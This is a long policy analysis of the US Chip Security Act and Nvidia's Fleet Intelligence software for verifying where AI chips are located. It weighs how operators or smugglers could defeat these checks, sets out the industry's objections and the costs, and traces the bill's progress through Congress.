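The operator controls the agent. An operator can turn off chip attestation or the inventory by changing one line in a settings file for each, and can remove the server from the service with a single command. The agent's design makes sending data to Nvidia optional, according to Nvidia's *Architecture* page. An operator could also rewrite the open-source agent to report false temperatures or extra servers. This control is a serious weakness if the software has to detect smuggling by the customer running it. It is not a flaw in a maintenance tool, because a customer has no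 reason to falsify the data on its own dashboard.

### How a chip attests to its identity

Chip attestation is the part that an operator would find hardest to fake. Nvidia describes the process in its announcement of the service's general release:

1. The agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs them with a key that Nvidia's own certificates vouch for.
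3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The agent also stores an internet address for fetching a nonce, a random number used once. This suggests that each check includes a new challenge, as a ping does.

A pass shows that the operator has access to a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware. A dummy server or a sticker with a copied serial number would fail. But the process Nvidia describes doesn't measure distance. A Blackwell chip would produce the same signature in Shenzhen as in Johor, and its operator could relay the signature through a computer in Malaysia.

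### Where the location comes from

Nvidia has given only a general account of how the software locates a chip. An Nvidia official told Reuters in December 2025 that the software would use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The official said it would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services can. When heise online asked about the method, Nvidia did not directly confirm it.

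The dashboard also groups servers by "compute zone", a label that the operator supplies and that normally names a data center, state or country. Since version 1.4.2 of the service, the agent on the customer's server has passed on this label, and servers without one appear as "Unassigned", according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide. The operator can change or erase the label with one command, so a compute zone called "Kuala Lumpur" is no better evidence of a server's location than an entry on a shipping form.

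Besides these labels, the service keeps separate location fields for each server and each zone. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation record that version 1.9 renamed one of these fields from "geoLocation" to "location", but they don't explain how Nvidia fills the fields in. If Nvidia looks up the server's internet address, an operator can mislead it by routing the traffic through another country, and the agent has a standard setting for doing that. If Nvidia instead times the replies, the detour would only make the chip look farther away.

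Even timing can locate a chip only if the chip signs the reply while the clock is running. If Nvidia times the agent instead, it learns the location of the computer running the agent, which may not be the one that holds the chips. Nvidia could combine its two techniques by timing the chip's signed reply to a challenge, but it has not described doing so, although its daily chip attestation already includes most of what this would require.

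The design does have one practical advantage over a landmark server that sends out challenges. The agent starts the connection from inside the data center, so the owner doesn't have to open its firewall to unsolicited messages from outside.

### Which chips it supports

Fleet Intelligence initially supported the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the two generations after it. Version 1.4 added the Ampere and Ada Lovelace families. But chip attestation works only on Blackwell and newer chips, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide.

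| Generation | Examples | Health data and inventory | Chip attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, GB300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia's software could not have cryptographically verified the H100s and H200s that Alan Hao Hsu bought in the Gatekeeper case. For those chips, Nvidia has only the software agent's report from the operator's own server. This may change, since the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that the security modules in existing Nvidia chips could probably sign timed replies after a firmware update. Nvidia may see little commercial reason to develop that update for an older generation of chips, even though smugglers have bought them.

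### Who sees the data

The operator sees all the data on its dashboard. Companies that rent chips from a cloud provider can also use the service, and their alert rules are separate from the provider's. Nvidia runs the servers that receive the data, and has said that it gathers anonymous fault information from all users to help predict failures.

As far as Nvidia has disclosed, BIS has no dashboard of its own, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the records feed into BIS audits. Since version 1.5, operators have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which lets an auditor tell whether anyone edited the report afterwards. The signature doesn't show that the information was true when the agent sent it. Version 1.3, for example, fixed a bug that gave GB200 chips duplicate serial numbers,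 an accidental error that an auditor might mistake for fraud.

The data may also be deleted before auditors need it. The service keeps it for 365 days by default, and the customer can change this period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. US export rules generally require companies to keep their records for five years. An investigator who arrived two years after a server vanished might find that the most useful data had been deleted, unless somebody had saved a report. Operators can also have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for some time, but those machines still appear in inventory reports, and the service logs each removal.

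Fleet Intelligence's data does not show who is renting a chip or what they are training on it. For example, it could show that a server in Johor was busy all night, but not that the customer was a Chinese company.

### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and said that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia therefore couldn't switch off any chips it discovered in China through the service, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

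A smuggler would have had no reason to sign up for such a service. The general release followed in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. The software was free but still optional.

On November 6, 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A provider could presumably still run Nvidia chips without that status.

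On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still there. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips.

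Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence was monitoring more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is probably a small share of the total, because Nvidia ships millions of data center chips a year. It is probably also fewer than have already been smuggled into China, if Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is roughly right.

The announcement left out details that determine how effective the requirement would be. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models, total for its chips in use or penalty for a neocloud that refuses. The missing penalty may be the most important omission. Nvidia could stop supplying a neocloud that refused, but many neoclouds buy from server makers, which would also have to turn the customer away. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would receive any data outside an audit.

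It is also unclear who counts as a neocloud. Megaspeed clearly would, but a university or a bank would not, and a trading company that claims to be building its own data center might not. Nvidia could close this gap by making enrollment a condition of every foreign sale and comparing enrolled chips with its partners' delivery records. This would identify chips that were never enrolled, which are at least as suspicious as chips that stop reporting.

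### How the methods compare

| Method | What a good result shows | Whom one must trust | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | The chip's key is within a certain distance of a landmark | The landmark's operator, and the designer that protects the key | Chips in storage, and a new user in the same area |
| On-site audit | The servers were there on the day of the visit | The auditor, and whoever arranged the visit | Moves between visits, and dummies that nobody switches on |
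| Company attestation | The operator will vouch for its chips at legal risk | The company's managers and its internal records | Insiders who deceive the signer, and customers with hidden owners |
| Fleet Intelligence | Enrolled chips are reporting, and Blackwell or newer ones are genuine | Nvidia, and the operator that controls the agent | Chips that nobody enrolled, and customers with hidden owners |

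The methods work better together because they fail in different ways, so a smuggler who can fool one would need a different trick for each of the others. Fleet Intelligence can reveal within minutes that a site has stopped reporting, a ping can narrow down the location of a chip that still responds, and an auditor can find out why other chips don't.

### Whether Fleet Intelligence would satisfy the bill

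Commerce could probably accept Fleet Intelligence under the June text. The software might count as ping-based verification if the department regarded Nvidia's servers as trusted landmarks. Otherwise, Commerce could approve it under the clause for other mechanisms, which must show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern. Fleet Intelligence doesn't require new hardware and can't disable a chip, so it avoids two of the most contentious issues. Commerce is also limited to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, which favors a product already running on 100,000 chips.

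On the evidence Nvidia has published, it is hard to see how the software could provide significant confidence about the location of an H200, which can't attest through the service. The case for approving it is better for Blackwell, but an operator can still turn off the check, and Nvidia has not shown that the chip itself signs the reply that Nvidia times. Nvidia could fix both problems, probably without redesigning the chip, by timing a signed challenge and treating a disabled check as a failed one.

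Nvidia's conflict of interest would be harder to fix. The company would run the landmark servers, interpret the results and decide whether to investigate its own customers. The June text doesn't guarantee that BIS would hear about a failed check, so Nvidia could be the only party outside the data center that knew. Commerce could reduce this problem by requiring Nvidia to report failures or by having someone else run the servers.

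The other obstacle is that Nvidia's requirement applies only to its own chips at foreign neoclouds, while the bill applies to covered chips that go to any foreign buyer, including those that AMD and other companies design. Commerce would need another method for the rest. For example, it could accept an improved version of Fleet Intelligence for Blackwell and newer chips, and require unannounced audits for H100s and H200s until Nvidia adds chip attestation for them.

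## Industry objections and the replies

A former congressional staff member who dealt with Nvidia for several months called the company the biggest opponent of the Chip Security Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). But much of the public argument against the bill has come from trade associations that Nvidia belongs to. Most of their objections predate Representative Huizenga's amendment of June 2026, and some concern wording that he has since removed.

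### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group for American chip companies, issued a statement against the bill on March 3, 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, said the group could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). He added that rushing to require unproven features could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

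Parts of that description no longer fit. Under the June text, requirements can vary by region and company, so the mandate isn't a blanket one. Commerce can also accept inspections instead of an on-chip mechanism, and it would have to choose another method if pings proved infeasible. The "untested" objection is harder to dismiss, because pings have not yet had a large public trial on AI chips.

SIA, TechNet and other associations had made the same case at greater length in a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Transformer, they called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress passed anything. They argued that a controlled demonstration shows little about how a method would perform on tens of millions of chips, some of them held by people trying to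 defeat it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose deploying the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt it. That criticism of their tactics is fair, but it doesn't show that pings would work at scale. Congress would learn more from a trial at a few dozen data centers than from another exchange of letters, and neither Nvidia nor Commerce needed a new law to run one. The June text requires a study, but Commerce would lead it and would have to propose a rule soon afterward, regardless of the results.

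Supporters can also make tracking sound too easy. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Financial Times that "Amazon can tell you where a package is at any given moment", according to Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. But Amazon relies on scans by drivers and warehouse workers, which end when the package is delivered, and the problem with AI chips usually starts after delivery.

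### What Nvidia told Foster

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who leads the House bill with Huizenga, says Nvidia has been much less doubtful in private. MIT Technology Review published his account on November 12, 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes it. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, he said, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Foster also said he hadn't asked them why the company was not adopting tracking voluntarily.

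The story rests on the word of one lawmaker, Foster, who has an interest in passing his bill. But he is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, and the independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* in May 2025 agreed with him that the tracking technology was readily available. Nvidia has also made a similar but weaker statement in public. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", which, unlike "of course we can", leaves open how long the work would take and how good the result would be.

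Neither remark addresses the harder question of whether tracking would work against a customer who tried to defeat it. Even if a company built a ping system in good faith, smugglers might be able to copy the keys.

Nvidia's public position changed quickly that autumn. In October, according to Bot Mutiny, the magazine asked whether Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, could prevent smuggling. Nvidia didn't answer directly. It replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion of controlled US products, a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power. On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed the software to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen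 Huang*, 2026). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that government and industry would have to work together. After that testimony, Nvidia can hardly argue that tracking software is useless, though it can still dispute who should require it.

### Time and disconnected sites

Critics had a better case on timing, because Senator Cotton's original text allowed 180 days and major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, replied that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside its processors. Transformer reported that IAPS thought the work might take as little as six months. The current text allows a year and doesn't require any method that needs physical changes to the hardware, so this objection is now much weaker.

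The trade associations also pointed out that many data centers are "air-gapped", meaning that they have little or no connection to the internet. A landmark server can't reach a chip in such a building. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that these sites could use audits or company attestations instead, which the June text allows. A military laboratory in an allied country, for example, could admit an auditor twice a year and keep its machines offline. But a smuggler could also claim that a warehouse is air-gapped, so Commerce would need to decide who may use these alternatives and what evidence they must provide.

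Machines could also keep track of one another. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that constantly check whether their neighbors are still there. These checks show only that the machines are together, not where they are, so a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. They could work well alongside an inspection, because an auditor who confirmed the location of a few machines would have some evidence about the rest. They would be less useful against a smuggler who moves an entire data center's worth of servers at once.

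### The backdoor dispute

In the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said that Nvidia's H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Nvidia had made the H20, a weaker chip, for China to comply with US export controls. The regulator summoned the company and demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Transformer reported that the American proposals to track chips appeared to have fueled Beijing's suspicions. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave the regulator another reason to raise the alarm.

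Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the accusation in an early August blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He also criticized "pundits and policymakers" who wanted built-in controls that could disable a chip remotely. Reber called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

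Nvidia's post does not mention location verification. In it, Nvidia accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user", and the company announced such a feature four months later. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this concession to argue that location pings would be acceptable on Nvidia's own terms. It says the software would be visible to the chip's owner and could not slow the chip down or monitor its computations.

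A location check won't catch smugglers if customers can switch it off without consequences, but if the law requires the check, it isn't optional in the sense Reber meant. The two positions are still closer than they look, because the owner could remain able to turn the software off and keep using the chip, but someone would then ask where the chip was. That is closer to a reporting requirement than to remote control of the chip, though some customers will dislike it just as much.

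### Whether a check makes chips less secure

Luke O'Grady made a more detailed security objection to the original bill in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. American hospitals, companies and military systems use the same chips that Nvidia sells abroad, so someone who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might be able to locate the most sensitive American systems or shut them down. Older chips could keep the flaw for years after manufacturers had fixed it in newer ones.

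O'Grady is right that the same software would probably end up on chips everywhere, and any program that accepts outside messages can have bugs. The danger of a bug depends on what the program can do. A ping program only has to pass messages to and from the chip. It doesn't need to be able to stop the chip or read its memory, so an attacker who took it over would usually need a second flaw to do worse than fake a location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that large cloud companies already use the signing features involved to prove that nobody has tampered with their chips.

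The collected results may be a more attractive target than the program. The record of chips that Commerce could keep would show where allied countries' AI data centers are, and a foreign intelligence service would very much want that information.

O'Grady had a point about kill switches, because the bill's text at the time called for a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. Later versions dropped that part of the study, and the June text says Congress isn't requiring kill switches, though it doesn't ban them. Another clause tells Commerce to "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", but the U.S. House text applies it only to later improvements, not to the first set of mechanisms. Extending it to both would be an easy concession to the industry.

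Nvidia and O'Grady also cite the Clipper chip, a device that the National Security Agency promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls and data. Each chip carried a field that let the government recover the key and listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw a year later, and the project collapsed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that pings need no new hardware, can't read anyone's data, and would follow public rules instead of a classified algorithm. These are real differences, and the second is the most important because a location check doesn't involve a key to the customer's data.

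The researcher Matt Blaze showed that Clipper users could forge the government's field and keep the strong encryption, evading the mechanism while appearing to comply with it. O'Grady instead describes the flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the backdoor. Blaze's finding is a warning for the bill, because a chip that sends a valid signature from the wrong place would be the same kind of failure.

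The dispute with Beijing could matter most for legal sales. The bill applies to any covered chip exported to a foreign country, including H200s that BIS licenses for China. China's regulator would have to accept an American location check, or American inspectors, in Chinese data centers. After what happened with the H20, it might well refuse. If it did, Commerce would have to accept a weaker assurance or stop the sales.

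### Whether buyers would switch to Chinese chips

The argument about lost sales, like much of the security argument, is about customers' trust. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another association that includes Nvidia, made the sales argument in March 2026 in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, which appears in DQIndia. Flynn predicted that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". He wrote that some allied governments are already replacing American software and that a tracking mandate would give the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI. He considers these governments' worries unfounded, but customers can still act on them.

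Flynn accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but he objects to a government mandate. Nvidia has since blurred that distinction by requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence for export compliance. A data center owner in Johor who distrusts Washington may not care whether the instruction came from the Commerce Department or from a supplier trying to satisfy it. Nvidia announced the requirement only on November 30, so it is too early to know whether any customers have left because of it.

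Chinese companies would need enough good chips to sell before many buyers could switch. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, as saying that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. On those figures, a buyer replacing 1,000 top American chips would need about 5,000 from Huawei now and 17,000 in 2027, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. FDD Action lobbies for the bill, and the 2027 figure is a forecast. The comparison also leaves out price and how well the chips work together.

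The evidence on supply supports the same conclusion, however. In 2025, Transformer described Huawei as far behind in quality and scale, with Chinese manufacturing capacity still limited. Huawei has had trouble getting chips made at home, and it allegedly obtained more than 2 million from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Smuggling is further evidence, because Chinese buyers who could get equally good chips from Huawei would have little reason to pay middlemen for relabeled Nvidia boards and risk losing the shipment.

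The objection is stronger over a longer period and for smaller customers. Transformer mentioned reports of plans to triple China's AI chip output in 2026, and Commerce's rule might not take effect until the end of 2027. A government that wants a few thousand chips to run existing models rather than train its own might find Huawei's good enough. Flynn is particularly concerned about developing countries, where Chinese AI companies are already courting governments. The bill addresses this with an annual review of foreign chips and a waiver, but by the time Commerce could show that buyers were leaving, some would have signed multiyear contracts for Chinese equipment.

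O'Grady also argues that tracking would make the chips worse, because it would need extra components, power and processing time. That might be true of a new hardware design, but it seems wrong for a software ping, since signing a short message takes about a millisecond and a chip might do it a few times a day.

Flynn also complained that the version of the bill then before the committee raised the possibility of "workload verification". Foreign companies have good reason to dislike this, because it could expose their research or their customers' business. The June text doesn't mention it, but the later reviews are broad enough that it could return, so Flynn's members have some reason to ask for an explicit exclusion.

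### The argument that tracking would help sales

Supporters argue that location verification would help chipmakers compete. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that if the government can't tell honest buyers from smugglers, it has to restrict whole regions or put up with smuggling. The license requirements that BIS imposed on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026 are an example of such regional restrictions. But the bill would not require BIS to drop them in return for tracking.

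Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology made a similar case in a letter to congressional leaders in June 2026. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes their prediction of "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. These companies work in verification, so the law would probably bring them customers. They may still be right, but their letter is weak evidence that chip companies would benefit too.

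The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the costs of bills for Congress, has no such stake. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), it expected the bill to lead BIS to deny more export licenses. It gave no figure, and Congress may want a license denied if the buyer is a front company. Still, the prediction is somewhat at odds with the promise of faster approvals.

American business is less united on this than the trade associations' letters suggest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent on October 6, highlights the Chamber's support for provisions on cybersecurity, orbiting data centers and organized shoplifting, but not for the chip bills. Its list of objections begins with limits on share buybacks and the government's rights to contractors' data, which suggests that chip tracking was not the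 Chamber's most urgent concern.

### What it would cost

The government's own costs would be small. CBO estimated in May 2026 that the committee's version of the bill would cost $12 million through 2031. This would pay for ten more BIS employees, at about $240,000 each per year, to finish the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, so it isn't guaranteed.

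Flynn and the associations that signed the July letter would rather give BIS more money and staff than require tracking. But the two measures complement each other. A larger BIS would still need to know which of several thousand data centers to visit, and someone would have to investigate the failed checks that tracking produced. Ten people could not do much of that investigating on top of the work CBO lists. The industry could ask Congress to add more money for BIS to this bill.

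CBO also found that the bill contains a "private-sector mandate", meaning a new legal duty for companies, that would cost them less than $214 million a year. This estimate covers only companies that don't need a license but would have to give Commerce information on request. It is not the bill's total cost to the industry, because it leaves out the cost of the chip security mechanisms. Nobody is entitled to an export license, so new conditions for getting one don't count as mandates under the law that governs these estimates.

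| Cost | Who would pay | What CBO estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more BIS employees | The government | $12 million through 2031 |
| Answering Commerce's requests for information | Companies without a license requirement | Less than $214 million a year |
| Installing and running chip security mechanisms | Undecided | No estimate |

CBO's reasoning works for a shipment to Malaysia, which now generally needs a license. It works less well for a shipment to a German company in Frankfurt, which can usually buy the same chips without a license, because the bill would require a location verification mechanism for those chips too. The legal burden on companies may therefore be larger than CBO's category suggests.

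The missing cost figure depends mostly on the verification method. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for a network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 per chip if spread over a million chips. By comparison, Alan Hao Hsu paid about $22,500 for each H100 in the Gatekeeper case. Inspections cost small buyers much more per server. If each visit cost $15,000, four visits a year would cost $60 per server at a site with 1,000 servers and $6,000 per server at a site with ten. A university with ten servers would have a good reason to prefer pings, even if it disliked tracking.

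### Resellers in Southeast Asia

Server resellers have thinner margins and fewer lawyers than Nvidia. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, the server supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported extra safeguards if they got chips to the right people, but worried about delays and about "vilifying an entire region".

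Rudometkin was talking about the November 2026 rule on licenses and remote access, not the Chip Security Act, but his complaint would apply to the Act too. A firm selling to a data center in Malaysia or Singapore would need a license for the shipment and then a way to verify the chips' location afterwards. The bill's flexibility could make the regional stigma worse. Commerce might reasonably require more checks in Malaysia than in Germany because more smuggling has gone through Malaysia, and an honest buyer in Kuala Lumpur would face those extra checks.

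Huizenga removed one burden. The associations objected in 2025 to "burdensome" reporting requirements, and his June text lets the Commerce Department decide whether to impose any. This helps resellers but makes the checks less useful.

### Privacy and local data laws

The privacy problem mainly concerns business secrets and governments that don't want American officials monitoring machines on their territory, since a data center's location seldom reveals much about any person. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that companies already collect far more than a rough location. For example, operators record each chip's power use, which could reveal when a customer is training a model.

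This is a good argument for pings, which contain nothing from the customer's files, but a weaker one for Fleet Intelligence, which sends power and workload data to Nvidia. A regulator in a country with strict data laws could reasonably accept pings and refuse Fleet Intelligence. A local company that Commerce trusted could run the landmark server and send abroad only a list of which chips had passed or failed, which would keep even the timing data inside the country.

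The same group exaggerates when it says that the data stays with companies unless there is a problem to report. That described the reporting duty in earlier versions of the bill fairly well, and no version requires a live feed to the government. But Commerce could still demand the data for its own record of chips, and a foreign government that read the bill would notice this.

The June text leaves most of this conflict for Commerce to resolve in its rule. A company subject to both that rule and a conflicting local law would need the conflict resolved before it bought the chips, or it might have to break one country's law to comply with the other's.

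### The criticism that the bill is too weak

Each of these concessions makes the bill easier for the industry to accept, but some also make it easier for smugglers to evade. Letting air-gapped sites use audits is sensible, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were meant to fool auditors. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research group BISI, lists such replicas among the ways smugglers pass inspections. It also describes the bill as shifting enforcement from licensing paperwork to trackers on the chips themselves. The bill would permit that shift, but Commerce could also comply by accepting company attestations, which are more paperwork.

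Bot Mutiny reports that MIT Technology Review judged pings the hardest to get around of the methods the bill lists. FAI concedes that pings are weaker than a tamper-proof mechanism built into the hardware, but argues that designing one would take a lot more research. It also argues that a software check would still deter large projects because they would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. The deterrence argument is persuasive if faking each chip's location is about as hard as faking the first, but much less so if one technical trick works on all of them.

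Senator Tom Cotton and his colleagues made a similar defense in a March 2026 letter published by his office. They conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that the tricks used in past cases showed the need for newer methods. They also wrote that their bill would require location verification for controlled chips. The House committee's version, released the same month, does not strictly require it.

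Commerce could use its rule to make up for some of this weakness. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings for initial detection and ordering a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. They also suggest stricter checks on who owns the buyer, which would help identify front companies that keep their chips where they said they would. The June text allows Commerce to require this combination, but it also allows Commerce to require only a signed statement once a year.

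Foster wants to go much further. According to Bot Mutiny, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and a computer would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. He had already told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted regulators to stop improperly licensed chips from starting up, but the Chip Security Act as introduced left that out.

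Foster has not published a text, so the details are unknown. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes one version of the idea, from a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. Each license would cover a limited amount of computing, and the owner would have to renew it from time to time. A smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out, even if inspectors never found it. Nobody would need to investigate missing replies, which is the most expensive part of a ping system.

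A licensing requirement would strengthen nearly every objection to the present bill. A chip that needs permission to run is very close to what Reber meant by a kill switch, even if nobody ever sends it a signal to stop. Foreign customers would depend on an American license for as long as they owned the hardware, and Flynn's prediction about "tracking-free" Chinese chips would be easier to believe. Opponents will also point out that one of the bill's leading sponsors is planning this requirement while its supporters promise that location checks have nothing to do with disabling chips. If a licensing system failed for a day, thousands of legitimate machines might not restart, so O'Grady's worry about hospitals, which is far-fetched for a ping, would be reasonable.

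## Sponsors and progress in Congress before November 2026

By the end of October 2026, neither chamber of Congress had voted on the Chip Security Act. The only recorded vote was 42 to 0 in favor, in a House committee. The bill's sponsors had spent almost 18 months trying to get it to the floor.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Senator Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced S. 1705 on May 8, 2025. His office's announcement, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), presents the bill partly as a way to sell more chips. Cotton said that with better security the United States could "continue to expand access to U.S. technology without compromising our national security." Each year for three years, the Commerce Department would also recommend ways to loosen export controls, "thus streamlining shipments to more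 countries."

Representative Huizenga introduced the House companion, H.R. 3447, a week later, on May 15. He and his seven cosponsors were evenly divided between the parties. Most held posts dealing with China or intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga's *Huizenga, Foster, Moolenaar, and Krishnamoorthi Introduce the Chip Security Act*.

| Sponsor | Party and state | Relevant post or background |
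|---|---|---|
| Bill Huizenga | Republican, Michigan | Foreign Affairs subcommittee chair |
| Bill Foster | Democrat, Illinois | Physicist and former chip designer |
| John Moolenaar | Republican, Michigan | Chair of the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | Democrat, Illinois | Senior Democrat on the same select committee |
| Rick Crawford | Republican, Arkansas | Chair of the Intelligence Committee |
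| Darin LaHood | Republican, Illinois | Intelligence Committee member |
| Josh Gottheimer | Democrat, New Jersey | Intelligence Committee member |
| Ted Lieu | Democrat, California | Foreign Affairs Committee member |

The House sponsors talked more about smuggling than Cotton did. Moolenaar said China was using shell companies to get American technology for its military and for surveillance of its own people, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025). The select committee had recently raised the issue in a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

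The timing helps explain why both arguments appealed to lawmakers. The Trump administration had just abandoned the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips and had not announced a replacement. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that Trump was touring the Middle East that same week and announcing deals to send chips there. Lawmakers who liked those deals and lawmakers who distrusted them could both support location checks as a way to make the deals safer.

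The Senate bill also drew cosponsors from both parties. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined on May 20, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, joined in June. Two more Republicans also signed on, Jim Banks of Indiana in September and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and that was still the last official action on it as of June 2026.

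### The AI Action Plan

The White House gave the sponsors a useful argument on July 23, 2025, when it published *America's AI Action Plan*. The government-wide plan recommended that the Commerce Department and White House staff work with industry to explore using location verification, including features chips already had, to make sure advanced chips were not in countries of concern.

Republican sponsors have cited the AI Action Plan ever since. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, Moolenaar said it "advances President Trump's AI Action Plan by implementing location verification," according to the committee. Huizenga said the administration had given technical help with the text.

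The administration had endorsed the idea of location verification, as the sponsors said, but the plan only called for exploring it, which the administration could do without a new law. Nvidia's voluntary tracking software, announced that December, arguably fits the plan as well as the bill does. Technical help isn't an endorsement either, since federal agencies often help draft bills that the president has not agreed to support.

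### The first attempt to use the defense bill

At the end of August 2025, Huizenga drafted the bill as an amendment to the House version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026. He needed the House Rules Committee's permission to offer it on the floor. The Speaker picks the committee's majority, so House leaders have a lot of control over which amendments reach the floor.

The House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-255* (2025), issued on September 9, limited members to offering the amendments printed in it. The House passed the defense bill the next day, 231 to 196, without the Chip Security Act, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The amendment to add the Act therefore appears to have failed because the Rules Committee left it off the list, not because the House voted it down.

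The committee doesn't normally explain such choices. One possible reason is that the text wasn't ready. It was still labeled "Discussion Draft," and the Foreign Affairs Committee had not yet considered the bill. But Akin reported that the House version also left out two other measures on advanced chips, the GAIN AI Act and a bill on remote access. This suggests House leaders may have wanted to avoid a fight over chip exports in general. The next year's events support that explanation, because the Chip Security Act still didn't get a vote even though the Foreign Affairs Committee had by then approved it unanimously.

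### How the GAIN AI Act failed

The GAIN AI Act got further that year. It would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Banks led the measure in the Senate, and Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, put it in his manager's amendment to the defense bill.

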